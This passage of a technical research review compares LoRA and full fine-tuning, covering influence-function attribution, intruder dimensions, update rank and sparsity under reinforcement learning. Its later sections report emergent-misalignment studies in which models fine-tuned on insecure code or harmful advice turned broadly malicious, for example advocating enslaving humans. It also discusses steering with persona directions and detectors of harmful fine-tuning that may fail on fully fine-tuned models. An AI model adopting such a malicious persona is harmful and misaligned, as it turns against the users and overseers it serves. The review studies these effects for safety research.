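Vitel and Chhabra also trained different parameters from Yeh and colleagues. They trained LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices and computed attention influence from those adapters alone, so "attention layers" in their results means LoRA parameters. Scores computed from the B matrices of the value adapters detected the most flipped labels in all four models. The embeddings stayed frozen, so their gradients describe a change that training never made. This might put embeddings at a disadvantage, but Yeh and colleagues also froze them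 in one experiment, where the training comments shared few words with the test comment, and embedding scores still beat last-layer scores.

### Leaving out attention

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread evenly across layers, but they measured only the MLP part of each layer, so the result does not show how much their scores miss. They justified this restriction by the size of the MLPs and by earlier work that had located factual knowledge in MLPs. The second reason makes the attribution depend on a claim about where knowledge is stored.

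Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, measured how leaving out attention parameters affects influence scores. Their method traces a fine-tuned model's outputs back to its pretraining data, but this test used a single stage of training and a tiny model, with 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters. They scored 500 training passages for each of ten test passages. Their reference was conjugate gradient, a slow iterative method that approximates H⁻¹g without treating the layers as independent.

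The layerwise approximation had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the reference when it used both attention and MLP parameters, and 0.523 when it used only MLP parameters. Attention held 25% of the analysed parameters and contributed 14.5% of the total influence, about half as much per parameter as the MLPs. Bao and colleagues concluded that analysing only the MLPs is reasonable for large models.

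Restricting the analysis to MLP parameters seems reasonable for finding broadly relevant passages. The restriction lowered the correlation by 0.089, while the layerwise approximation had already lowered it from 1 to 0.612. A plain inner product of gradients, which ignores curvature, reached only 0.219. In this experiment, the choice of formula mattered more than the choice between MLPs and all the analysed parameters. But the restriction also saved only a modest amount of time, cutting the scoring of 500 passages from 3.6 seconds to 2.6.

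These correlations measure agreement with a better calculation of the same influence function. Bao and colleagues did not retrain the model without particular passages, so the correlations do not show whether removing a passage would change the output. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that, in neural networks, influence functions match retraining poorly and instead describe a more local change around the trained weights. The attention term for a single passage may also be large or have the opposite sign, so the overall share of 14.5% does not limit the error for that passage. Results from a model with 1.6 million analysed parameters are also weak evidence about a model with billions.

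### Output-layer gradients

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, went much further and kept only the output layer, that is, the unembedding matrix. Its gradient for an example is a sum over the tokens t of the response:

gradient for W = Σ_t α_t (π_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

Here h_t is the final hidden vector, π_t the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, e_t a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and α_t a fixed weight. All of these are available once the model has made its prediction, so gradients don't have to be passed back through the network. *Influcoder* discards this same layer as noise.

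The baseline for LESSER was LESS, the data selection method of Xia and colleagues. LESS briefly trains a LoRA adapter, computes the adapter's gradients at four checkpoints from that training, and rescales them as the Adam optimizer would. It then selects the training examples whose gradients are most similar to those of a few examples of the target task. LESSER keeps this selection rule but uses output-layer gradients from the original model, which cuts the computation for extracting gradients by a factor of 9.7.

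Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,196 and fully fine-tuned four models on each selection, for five target tasks. Test scores after LESSER and LESS differed by 1.3 points on average, although the two methods chose almost entirely different data. For Llama-2-7B, the two methods' sets of 5,000 had a mean Jaccard similarity (the number of shared examples divided by the number that appear in at least one set) of 0.037. This means they shared about 350 examples, compared with about 127 for two random sets of this size.

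LESS never computes gradients for the model's own weights, although the paper describes it as a full-gradient method, so this is not a comparison of one layer with the whole network. The two methods also differ in checkpoints and optimizer scaling, so the low overlap cannot be attributed to the missing layers alone. In a separate test at the starting weights, Zhang and colleagues did compare output-layer gradients with gradients for all of the model's own parameters. The resulting rankings of individual examples had a median correlation of 0.52.

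| Result | Output-layer gradients compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Gradients for all of the model's own parameters | Median rank correlation for single examples |
| 0.037 | LESS, with LoRA gradients at four checkpoints | Overlap of two sets of 5,000 examples, Llama-2-7B |
| 1.3 points | LESS, with LoRA gradients at four checkpoints | Mean gap in test score after full fine-tuning |

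None of these figures compares LoRA gradients with full gradients, so *LESSER* cannot settle how faithful LESS itself is to the full ranking.

The correlation of 0.52 with the full ranking is the cleanest evidence on what the omitted layers contribute. The median for each model ranged from 0.36 to 0.72. When Zhang and colleagues added the transformer's blocks one at a time, starting from the top, the correlation rose to 0.65 with half the blocks and to 1.00 with all of them. The missing information was therefore spread across the blocks, and recovering the order of single examples took most of the network. The partial gradient still excluded the input embeddings when the correlation reached 1.00, so the embeddings had almost no effect on the full ranking. This doesn't contradict Yeh and colleagues, who judged embedding scores by retraining, not by agreement with full gradients.

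The 1.3-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because random selection came within 2.6 points of LESSER on average. On many of the tasks, how the examples were selected made little difference. TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, was the only task where both methods beat random selection for every model and every number of examples, and even there LESSER sometimes scored well below LESS. With 1,000 examples and Llama-2-7B, LESS scored 54.6, LESSER 50.2 and random selection 49.4. But with Qwen3-4B, LESSER came within a point of LESS at 1,000 examples and was slightly ahead at 5,000 and 10,000.

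A further experiment supports LESSER more directly. Zhang and colleagues divided the pool into tenths by similarity score, trained a separate model on 500 examples from each tenth, and measured the loss on the target examples. Higher-scoring tenths generally gave lower loss, with a mean rank correlation of 0.71 for LESSER and 0.89 for LESS, compared with 0.06 for a method based on hidden-state similarity. Output-layer gradients therefore help predict which groups of data are useful, though somewhat less accurately than LESS does.

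### Choosing a batch and blaming an example

Two methods can pick different examples and still train similar models because each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, here of 128 examples. If the errors in single examples are independent, averaging makes them about 11 times smaller, while anything the examples have in common remains. Even two random batches had gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.81, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of random batches before comparing. The similarity between LESSER and LESS batches was then 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection and about zero between random batches. This suggests that the two methods move the model in partly the same direction, using mostly different data.

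Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment on choosing a teacher model, this time comparing output-layer gradients with gradients for all parameters. They ranked 10 to 14 candidate teachers by the gradients that each teacher's 2,048 answers produced in a student model. Output-layer gradients ranked the teachers almost the same way as full gradients, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 and the same top teacher each time. But they were unreliable for single answers. When the researchers used each kind of gradient to pick out the 64 most central answers, the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.12.

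Individual rankings do not always disagree this much. In reinforcement learning, 69% of the problems selected in the first round were the same whether the ranking used output-layer or full gradients. Each problem's gradient combined 16 sampled responses, so some averaging had already happened before the ranking. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half of 512 problems with coin flips, then selected 128 problems. The selection included 35 corrupted problems with full gradients and 38 with output-layer gradients, compared with an average of 64 if problems were chosen at random.

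For safety work, the same partial gradient may therefore be good enough to filter a dataset but not to identify the document responsible for a behaviour. A team that removes the riskiest tenth of its fine-tuning data can accept some wrong removals, provided that the removed group is worse on average. But if the team reports that one particular document caused a harmful answer, errors can't average out, and with a median correlation of 0.52, the wrong document could easily rank first. Averaging also doesn't correct an error shared by a whole class of examples, such as when their effect runs mainly through attention and the analysis covers only MLPs.

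Looking for a single source document is often a mistake, because Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on typical outputs was spread over many training sequences. Famous quotations were an exception. When the researchers traced one to the training data, the top results always contained the exact passage. MLP gradients alone were enough to find such an obvious source.

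## Do adapters and full fine-tuning change a model in the same way?

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score on a task, but comparisons of the weights before and after training show clear differences. Most of these comparisons use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the incoming vector lies along an input direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a number σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along a direction uᵢ. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and the directions are the singular vectors. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, so the update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts.

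### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors with the largest singular values in each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the original vectors and slightly changed their singular values. LoRA added new vectors with large singular values that resembled none of the original ones. The paper calls these new vectors intruder dimensions.

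To count intruders, the researchers took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix. They computed each vector's cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix, and counted it as an intruder if all the similarities were below a chosen threshold. They then added up the counts across the model's matrices.

A small example shows how a low-rank update can create an intruder. A 4 by 4 matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the four coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Adding 2.5 to every entry is a rank-one change. It raises the largest singular value from 4 to about 12.6, and the corresponding singular vector now has cosines of 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.43 with the original four. These are all below 0.6, so with that threshold the new vector is an intruder. Changing the 4 to a 5 instead would leave every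 singular vector unchanged. In a matrix with 4,096 dimensions, a new singular vector can be much less similar to the original ones, with a cosine as low as 1/64 with each of them.

In LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in adapters with ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16 on six classification tasks. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

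Besides rank, the constant α and the learning rate also affect the number of intruder dimensions. The researchers usually set α to twice the rank, which makes the scaling factor α/r equal to 2. When they fixed α at 8 instead, even adapters of very high rank had intruder dimensions. Higher learning rates also produced more of them.

Intruders are linked to forgetting, in which the model gets worse at things it could do before fine-tuning. Across RoBERTa adapters trained at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text. For LLaMA2-7B, forgetting was measured by the score on unrelated tests, and the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

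Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking them to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions with similar singular values made forgetting worse.

Yet LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, which had almost no intruders. Intruders therefore help explain why some LoRA models forget more than others, but full fine-tuning must cause forgetting in some other way. A researcher who studied only LoRA models could find a real cause of forgetting that barely exists in fully fine-tuned models. However, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, and when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence and each new adapter added its own intruders.

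### The rank of a full update

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured how much rank an adapter would need to reproduce most of a full fine-tuning update. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, then calculated the rank needed to capture 90% of each matrix's weight change (by sum of squared singular values). Even after 0.25 billion tokens, this was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. It rose with more training and was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

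Biderman and colleagues warned against overinterpreting this result. A low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it, and reproducing the whole weight difference may require a higher rank than performing the task does. They also measured rank only for continued pretraining, which uses far more data than ordinary fine-tuning.

The answer also depends on how one measures rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared updates from full fine-tuning with random matrices of the same shape. The table gives results for a Qwen2.5-0.5B model fine-tuned on instructions, as percentages of the maximum possible rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is low when one direction dominates.

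| Measure | Full update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the total | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The update looks almost random by the first measure, but by the last measure it is 4.5 times more concentrated than a random matrix. Both results are accurate because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. An adapter can represent the strong directions but not the whole tail.

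Some of the tail seems dispensable. In the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model into its instruction-following version, removing the weakest directions, which held 1.1% of the total, had no measurable effect on the GSM8K mathematics test. Removing a larger set that held 59% of the total lowered the score by 4.2 points.

It is hard to predict what an update does from its singular values alone. Altaf gave the same base model an update with exactly the real singular values but random directions, and its GSM8K score fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. Shrinking the real update evenly, to about 75% of its size, raised the instruction-following model's score by 3.4 points, more than shrinking only the update's weaker directions did. This suggests that the intruder experiments could add a control that shrinks the whole adapter by a comparable amount, to see whether forgetting falls as much.

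### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues found that the gap in task performance between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data and the LoRA rank. After continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on the HumanEval coding test, against 22.4% for the best LoRA model, at rank 256. After training on a smaller set of coding instructions, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, while rank 16 reached 36% after four passes through the data.

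Thinking Machines makes the strongest case for equivalence in *LoRA Without Regret*. The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate in every condition. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when it had adapters on all layers, especially the MLPs, and enough adapter parameters for the amount of information in the data. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and in some settings it did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches at any rank. Attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, although the two had almost the same number of parameters. The attribution studies described earlier that put adapters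 only on query and value matrices therefore don't meet the conditions for a match.

Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Thinking Machines argues that each answer provides only about one bit of information, namely whether it was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model.

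A more recent comparison also shows how much the learning rate matters. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, with up to 15 random seeds per condition. When the models learned from the safety labels alone, full fine-tuning scored two to three points higher than adapters at conventional learning rates. The encoder was the only model for which they tuned both methods' learning rates with the same search. After that tuning, the two methods were equivalent on the encoder within a margin set in advance.

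These results are good evidence that LoRA can learn a task as well as full fine-tuning. But equal scores don't imply equal internal changes, because a score depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs tested. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and every training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Full fine-tuning raises both weights equally and ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. If only w₁ can change, training ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Both models fit the data perfectly, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.

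Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to nearly equal accuracy on each task, yet the fully fine-tuned models forgot more. Changing only LoRA's α also left task accuracy about the same but changed the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting.

### Embedding and output layers

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares weight changes after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Full fine-tuning changed the model about seven times as much as LoRA did, relative to the size of the original weights. It also changed the embedding layer about a quarter as much as the MLP layers, and the output layer about two fifths as much, while the LoRA run changed neither.

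The sevenfold difference is weak evidence about LoRA in general because the runs were not matched. The LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter model, with its frozen weights compressed to four bits, and was measured after 100 steps. The full fine-tuning run used a 14-billion-parameter model and 200 steps. The finding that the embedding and output layers didn't change under LoRA is firmer, but it follows from where the adapters were placed. A researcher could put adapters on those layers too, but without adapters there, the weight difference can't show how full fine-tuning would have changed them.

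Verma argues that the embedding and output layers matter for behaviour. After full fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA model of the same size scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the difference to these layers, but the two runs also differed in numerical precision and number of steps. Putting the original embedding and output layers back into the fully fine-tuned model would test this explanation directly.

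Full fine-tuning does not always cause the drop either. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the best learning rate for each, the two resulting models had similar AIME scores.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates were nearly full rank. By this account, an analysis of a few layers would miss most of the change even when full fine-tuning alters only a minority of the weights.

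They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. Their appendix also gives results for a much smaller threshold, and for some models these are very different.

| Model and training algorithm | Moved by more than 0.00000001 | Moved by more than 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 48% | 19% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GRPO | 32% | 31% |

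The subnetwork disappears with a larger threshold. Verma counted weights that had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights and found none in either the LoRA run or the full fine-tuning run.

Even a threshold of zero misses some small changes, because models are usually stored in bfloat16, which rounds them away. This format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a change of 0.00005 rounds back to the original value, although it is five times the main threshold. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.0000076, which is below the main threshold, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged.

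Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it typically uses low learning rates. Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.0000005 in their own training runs. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at that rate a weight near 0.02 would need more than 100 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training, rather than using a fixed threshold. Between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between the two still holds under a better test. But most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient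 Distributed RL* (2026) also found that the gradients are dense and that the learning rate is the main influence on how many stored weights change.

Precision affected how many weights changed in Altaf's fine-tuning runs. In a first round that kept the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. In later runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. The later runs included DPO, a preference-training method that Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning. Rounding can also inflate the rank of an update. In the final reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, only 3% of the update's singular values were larger than rounding alone could produce.

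Some of the pattern may still be real. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.58, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance, and the changes formed visible stripes along rows and columns. Rounding could explain part of this overlap, since runs from the same model start with the same small weights, and a smaller update is enough to change a small weight after rounding. The distribution of changes across layers is less certain. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) used the same 0.00001 threshold as Mukherjee and colleagues but found most of the changes in the middle layers.

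The best evidence that the subnetwork matters comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who repeated the training with all other weights frozen. The resulting models scored as well as the fully trained ones or slightly better, averaging 72.2% against 69.8% on a mathematics test. This shows that changing the subnetwork is enough to learn the task. It doesn't show that the small changes elsewhere had no effect in the original run, or that only this subnetwork would work. Rank-1 adapters, which change the weights in a very different way, were also enough in the Thinking Machines experiments.

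### Using a LoRA model as a stand-in

A LoRA model is a reasonable substitute for a fully fine-tuned one when measuring how well a model can learn a task from a dataset of ordinary fine-tuning size, provided the adapters cover all layers and the learning rate is tuned for LoRA. Conclusions about behaviour on other kinds of input need a direct comparison with full fine-tuning, since models with equal task scores can forget different amounts. The choice of method can also matter for emergent misalignment.

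Findings about an adapter's weights are the least likely to carry over to full fine-tuning, because the researcher partly chooses the rank of the update and the layers it affects. The strong new directions that LoRA adds may also have no counterpart in a fully fine-tuned model, so a method that detects harmful fine-tuning by looking for them could work on every LoRA test model and fail on fully fine-tuned ones.

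Researchers can test whether a finding depends on the low-rank constraint by repeating the analysis at several ranks, keeping α at twice the rank. This takes little compute. If the finding fades as the rank rises, it probably depends on the constraint. If it persists, that is some evidence that it would also hold under full fine-tuning. But raising the rank can't show the effect of changes to embedding or output layers that have no adapter, so researchers also need at least one full fine-tuning run, on a smaller model if necessary.

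## Does emergent misalignment look the same under LoRA and full fine-tuning?

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The training data never mentioned harming anyone, but the model advocated enslaving humans in answers to unrelated questions. The usual measure of this emergent misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o's share was about 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the share was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

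Betley and colleagues also found the effect in open models, at about 5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but they had trained all of these models with LoRA. Two of the researchers later published a list of research questions, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, and its first question about the training process was what full fine-tuning would do.

### Small adapters and a shared direction

Most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from even smaller adapters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and produced the effect in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also reduced the trained part of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add a multiple of one vector to the layer's output. *Emergent Misalignment on a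 Budget* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result with an adapter on a single layer.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a misalignment direction from the activations of a rank-1 model. They steered the original model with it and removed it from the rank-1 model and two other fine-tunes. They concluded that different harmful datasets lead to a shared direction. Drake and Eberstadt note that all these models came from one instruction-tuned checkpoint.

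Other methods also suggest that misaligned models have something in common. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features, each with its own direction. Adding a feature they call the "toxic persona" misaligned the original model, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models trained with rank-32 adapters. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested three LoRA models. Restoring the original contributions of five attention heads cut misalignment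 from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training.

These interventions show that a direction or a few heads can control the behaviour, but not that models trained on different datasets all use the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on four harmful datasets. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Correcting for this reduced the cosine to 0.04. The highest corrected value was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, whereas repeated runs on the code data gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The code direction came from a LoRA model and the medical one from a fully fine-tuned model, so a difference in training method does not explain why the other pairs overlap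 so little.

### Insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, a comparison Betley and colleagues had left open. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on either the 6,000 insecure-code examples or secure answers to the same kind of requests, using either rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. Every run used the same prompt format and made one pass through the data in 750 steps of eight examples. Each model gave 800 answers to the eight questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

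Across four random seeds, the instruction-tuned model gave 109 misaligned answers out of 3,200 after LoRA training (3.41%) and 11 after full fine-tuning (0.34%). The secure-code controls gave three and six misaligned answers, respectively. The base model also gave misaligned answers more often after LoRA training (1.84%) than after full fine-tuning (0.06%).

The LoRA result varied a lot between seeds. Three of the four seeds gave between 2.9% and 5.5%, but the fourth gave 0.12%, the same as its secure control. A fifth seed, which the pooled figures leave out, gave 4.75%. Full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75%. Its learning rate was twice as high as LoRA's, but this does not explain the gap, because LoRA still gave 3.5% with the same learning rate and training script as full fine-tuning.

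However, the headline figures exaggerate the difference, because fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which the scoring never counts as misaligned. The table compares runs with the same seed. Its last column shows the number of misaligned answers divided by the number of coherent prose answers.

| Training | Learning rate | Misaligned answers, of 800 | Coherent prose answers | Misaligned share of prose |
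|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | 38 | about 620 | 6.1% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
| Full | 0.00001 | 7 | 429 | 1.6% |
| Full | 0.000003 | 6 | 196 | 3.1% |

Among prose answers, LoRA produced roughly two to six times as much misalignment as full fine-tuning, rather than 38 times as much. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six or seven misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt separately asked a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason before answering, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so answering in code was probably not hiding a large effect.

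### Rank and learning rate

If full fine-tuning produces less misalignment because it has more freedom, raising the LoRA rank should reduce misalignment too. At a learning rate of 0.00001, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, though each rank had only one seed.

The pattern partly reflects how far each adapter had trained. Drake and Eberstadt predicted that rank 1 would give more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, but the prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing. The runs below are ordered by final training loss.

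| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

In prose, misalignment rises and then falls as the loss decreases, which suggests that an adapter passes through a misaligned stage while it learns the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rank-32 adapter still gave 6.1% misalignment in prose after reaching a loss of 0.144 or less. Full fine-tuning, with losses in the middle of the table's range, also gave much less misalignment than adapters with similar losses.

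An earlier experiment found a different peak. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with three seeds each. Misalignment was highest at a rank of about 50, but the average rate was only about 2%, and most of it came from two of the questions. High ranks still produced some misalignment, which Cundy takes as evidence that limited capacity is not the only cause. The two studies may not conflict, since the table shows that the learning rate can reverse the order of ranks 1 and 64. But the rank that produces the most misalignment depends on the set-up.

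### The persona direction in the weights

To see whether the two methods also differ internally, Drake and Eberstadt measured how far each moved the model along a "persona direction". They computed this direction from the answers of LoRA models that had become misaligned, subtracting the average residual stream activations over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers.

Their main measure for the weights asks how much of an update writes along this direction. If p is the persona direction scaled to length 1, and ΔW is the weight difference for a matrix that writes to a residual stream of d numbers, the measure is

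enrichment = d‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For a random direction this is 1 on average. For the instruction-tuned model, it was 3.68 after LoRA training on insecure code and 1.71 after LoRA training on secure code. Full fine-tuning gave 1.43 and 1.45.

The LoRA update is more concentrated on the persona direction than the other updates are, but only about 0.07% of the squared update lies along that direction. This figure follows from an enrichment of 3.68 in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. The measurement was also restricted to five of the model's 64 layers, chosen because activations there had moved along the persona direction in the insecure-code models but not in the controls.

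Using a direction taken from misaligned LoRA models may also bias the comparison towards LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with a second direction, built from the original instruction-tuned model's answers when it was told to be evil or ethical. They predicted that LoRA updates would be concentrated on this direction too, but enrichment was between 1.04 and 1.49 for every model. Yet adding the second direction to the original instruction-tuned model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, while adding the first at the same strength had no effect on that model.

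The activation results are also mixed. On the answers used to build the persona direction, LoRA on insecure code moved the model's activations towards it, with a cosine of +0.17 at rank 1 and +0.05 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning moved them away, with a cosine of −0.10. On an independent set of answers, every version of the instruction-tuned model moved away, with cosines of −0.03 at rank 1, −0.08 at rank 64 and −0.21 under full fine-tuning. The methods kept the same order on both sets, but LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the activations in opposite directions only on the first. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona by about as much as insecure code did, so the harmful data didn't cause this movement.

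Concentration in the weights may not matter for behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning, which cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect. Checking only whether the gradient writes to those directions could therefore miss their role in training.

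### Does a small adapter reuse an existing persona?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to capacity. In their account, a small adapter can't easily learn a separate solution for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a persona that the model already has and that makes such code more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a dedicated solution without changing the persona. Cundy had proposed much the same idea a year earlier, comparing the adapter's strategy to method acting.

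The best support comes from blocking the persona direction while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code. This reduced average misalignment over three seeds from 5.1% to 1.2%, whereas blocking a random direction left it at 5.0%. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often. This is good evidence that the adapter was using the direction but could learn most of the task without it.

Evidence about full fine-tuning is less direct. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints from one run, starting at step 11, when most answers were still prose. The model soon learned to write insecure code, but misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, so it does not seem to have adopted the persona early and dropped it later. They infer a dedicated solution from the persona's apparent absence, but they did not identify the weights or components that make up that solution.

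They also found that moving along the persona direction lowered the training loss at the start of training, with a slope of −0.52 for insecure code, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning the slope was almost zero, as expected if the persona no longer helped with the training task. However, the slope at the start was also negative for secure code (−0.37), and adapters trained on secure code did not become misaligned. A persona that helps with the training task is evidently not enough to cause misalignment.

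The training losses make a shortage of capacity a less likely explanation for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. An adapter too small for the task should fit the data worse, but in the comparison that used the same script, LoRA finished with a loss of 0.16 to 0.17 and full fine-tuning with 0.20 to 0.22. Capacity may still explain the difference between ranks 1 and 64, where the larger adapter reached a lower loss. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could instead come from how each method changes the weights, which fits the earlier finding that LoRA adds strong new singular directions that full fine-tuning mostly does not.

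### Harmful advice under full fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment can occur under full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned model on bad medical advice, 22.1% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25.1% after LoRA. Training on good medical advice produced at most 1% misaligned answers with either method. Full fine-tuning also produced misaligned answers when the training data was risky financial advice (13.9%) or extreme-sports advice (6.4%).

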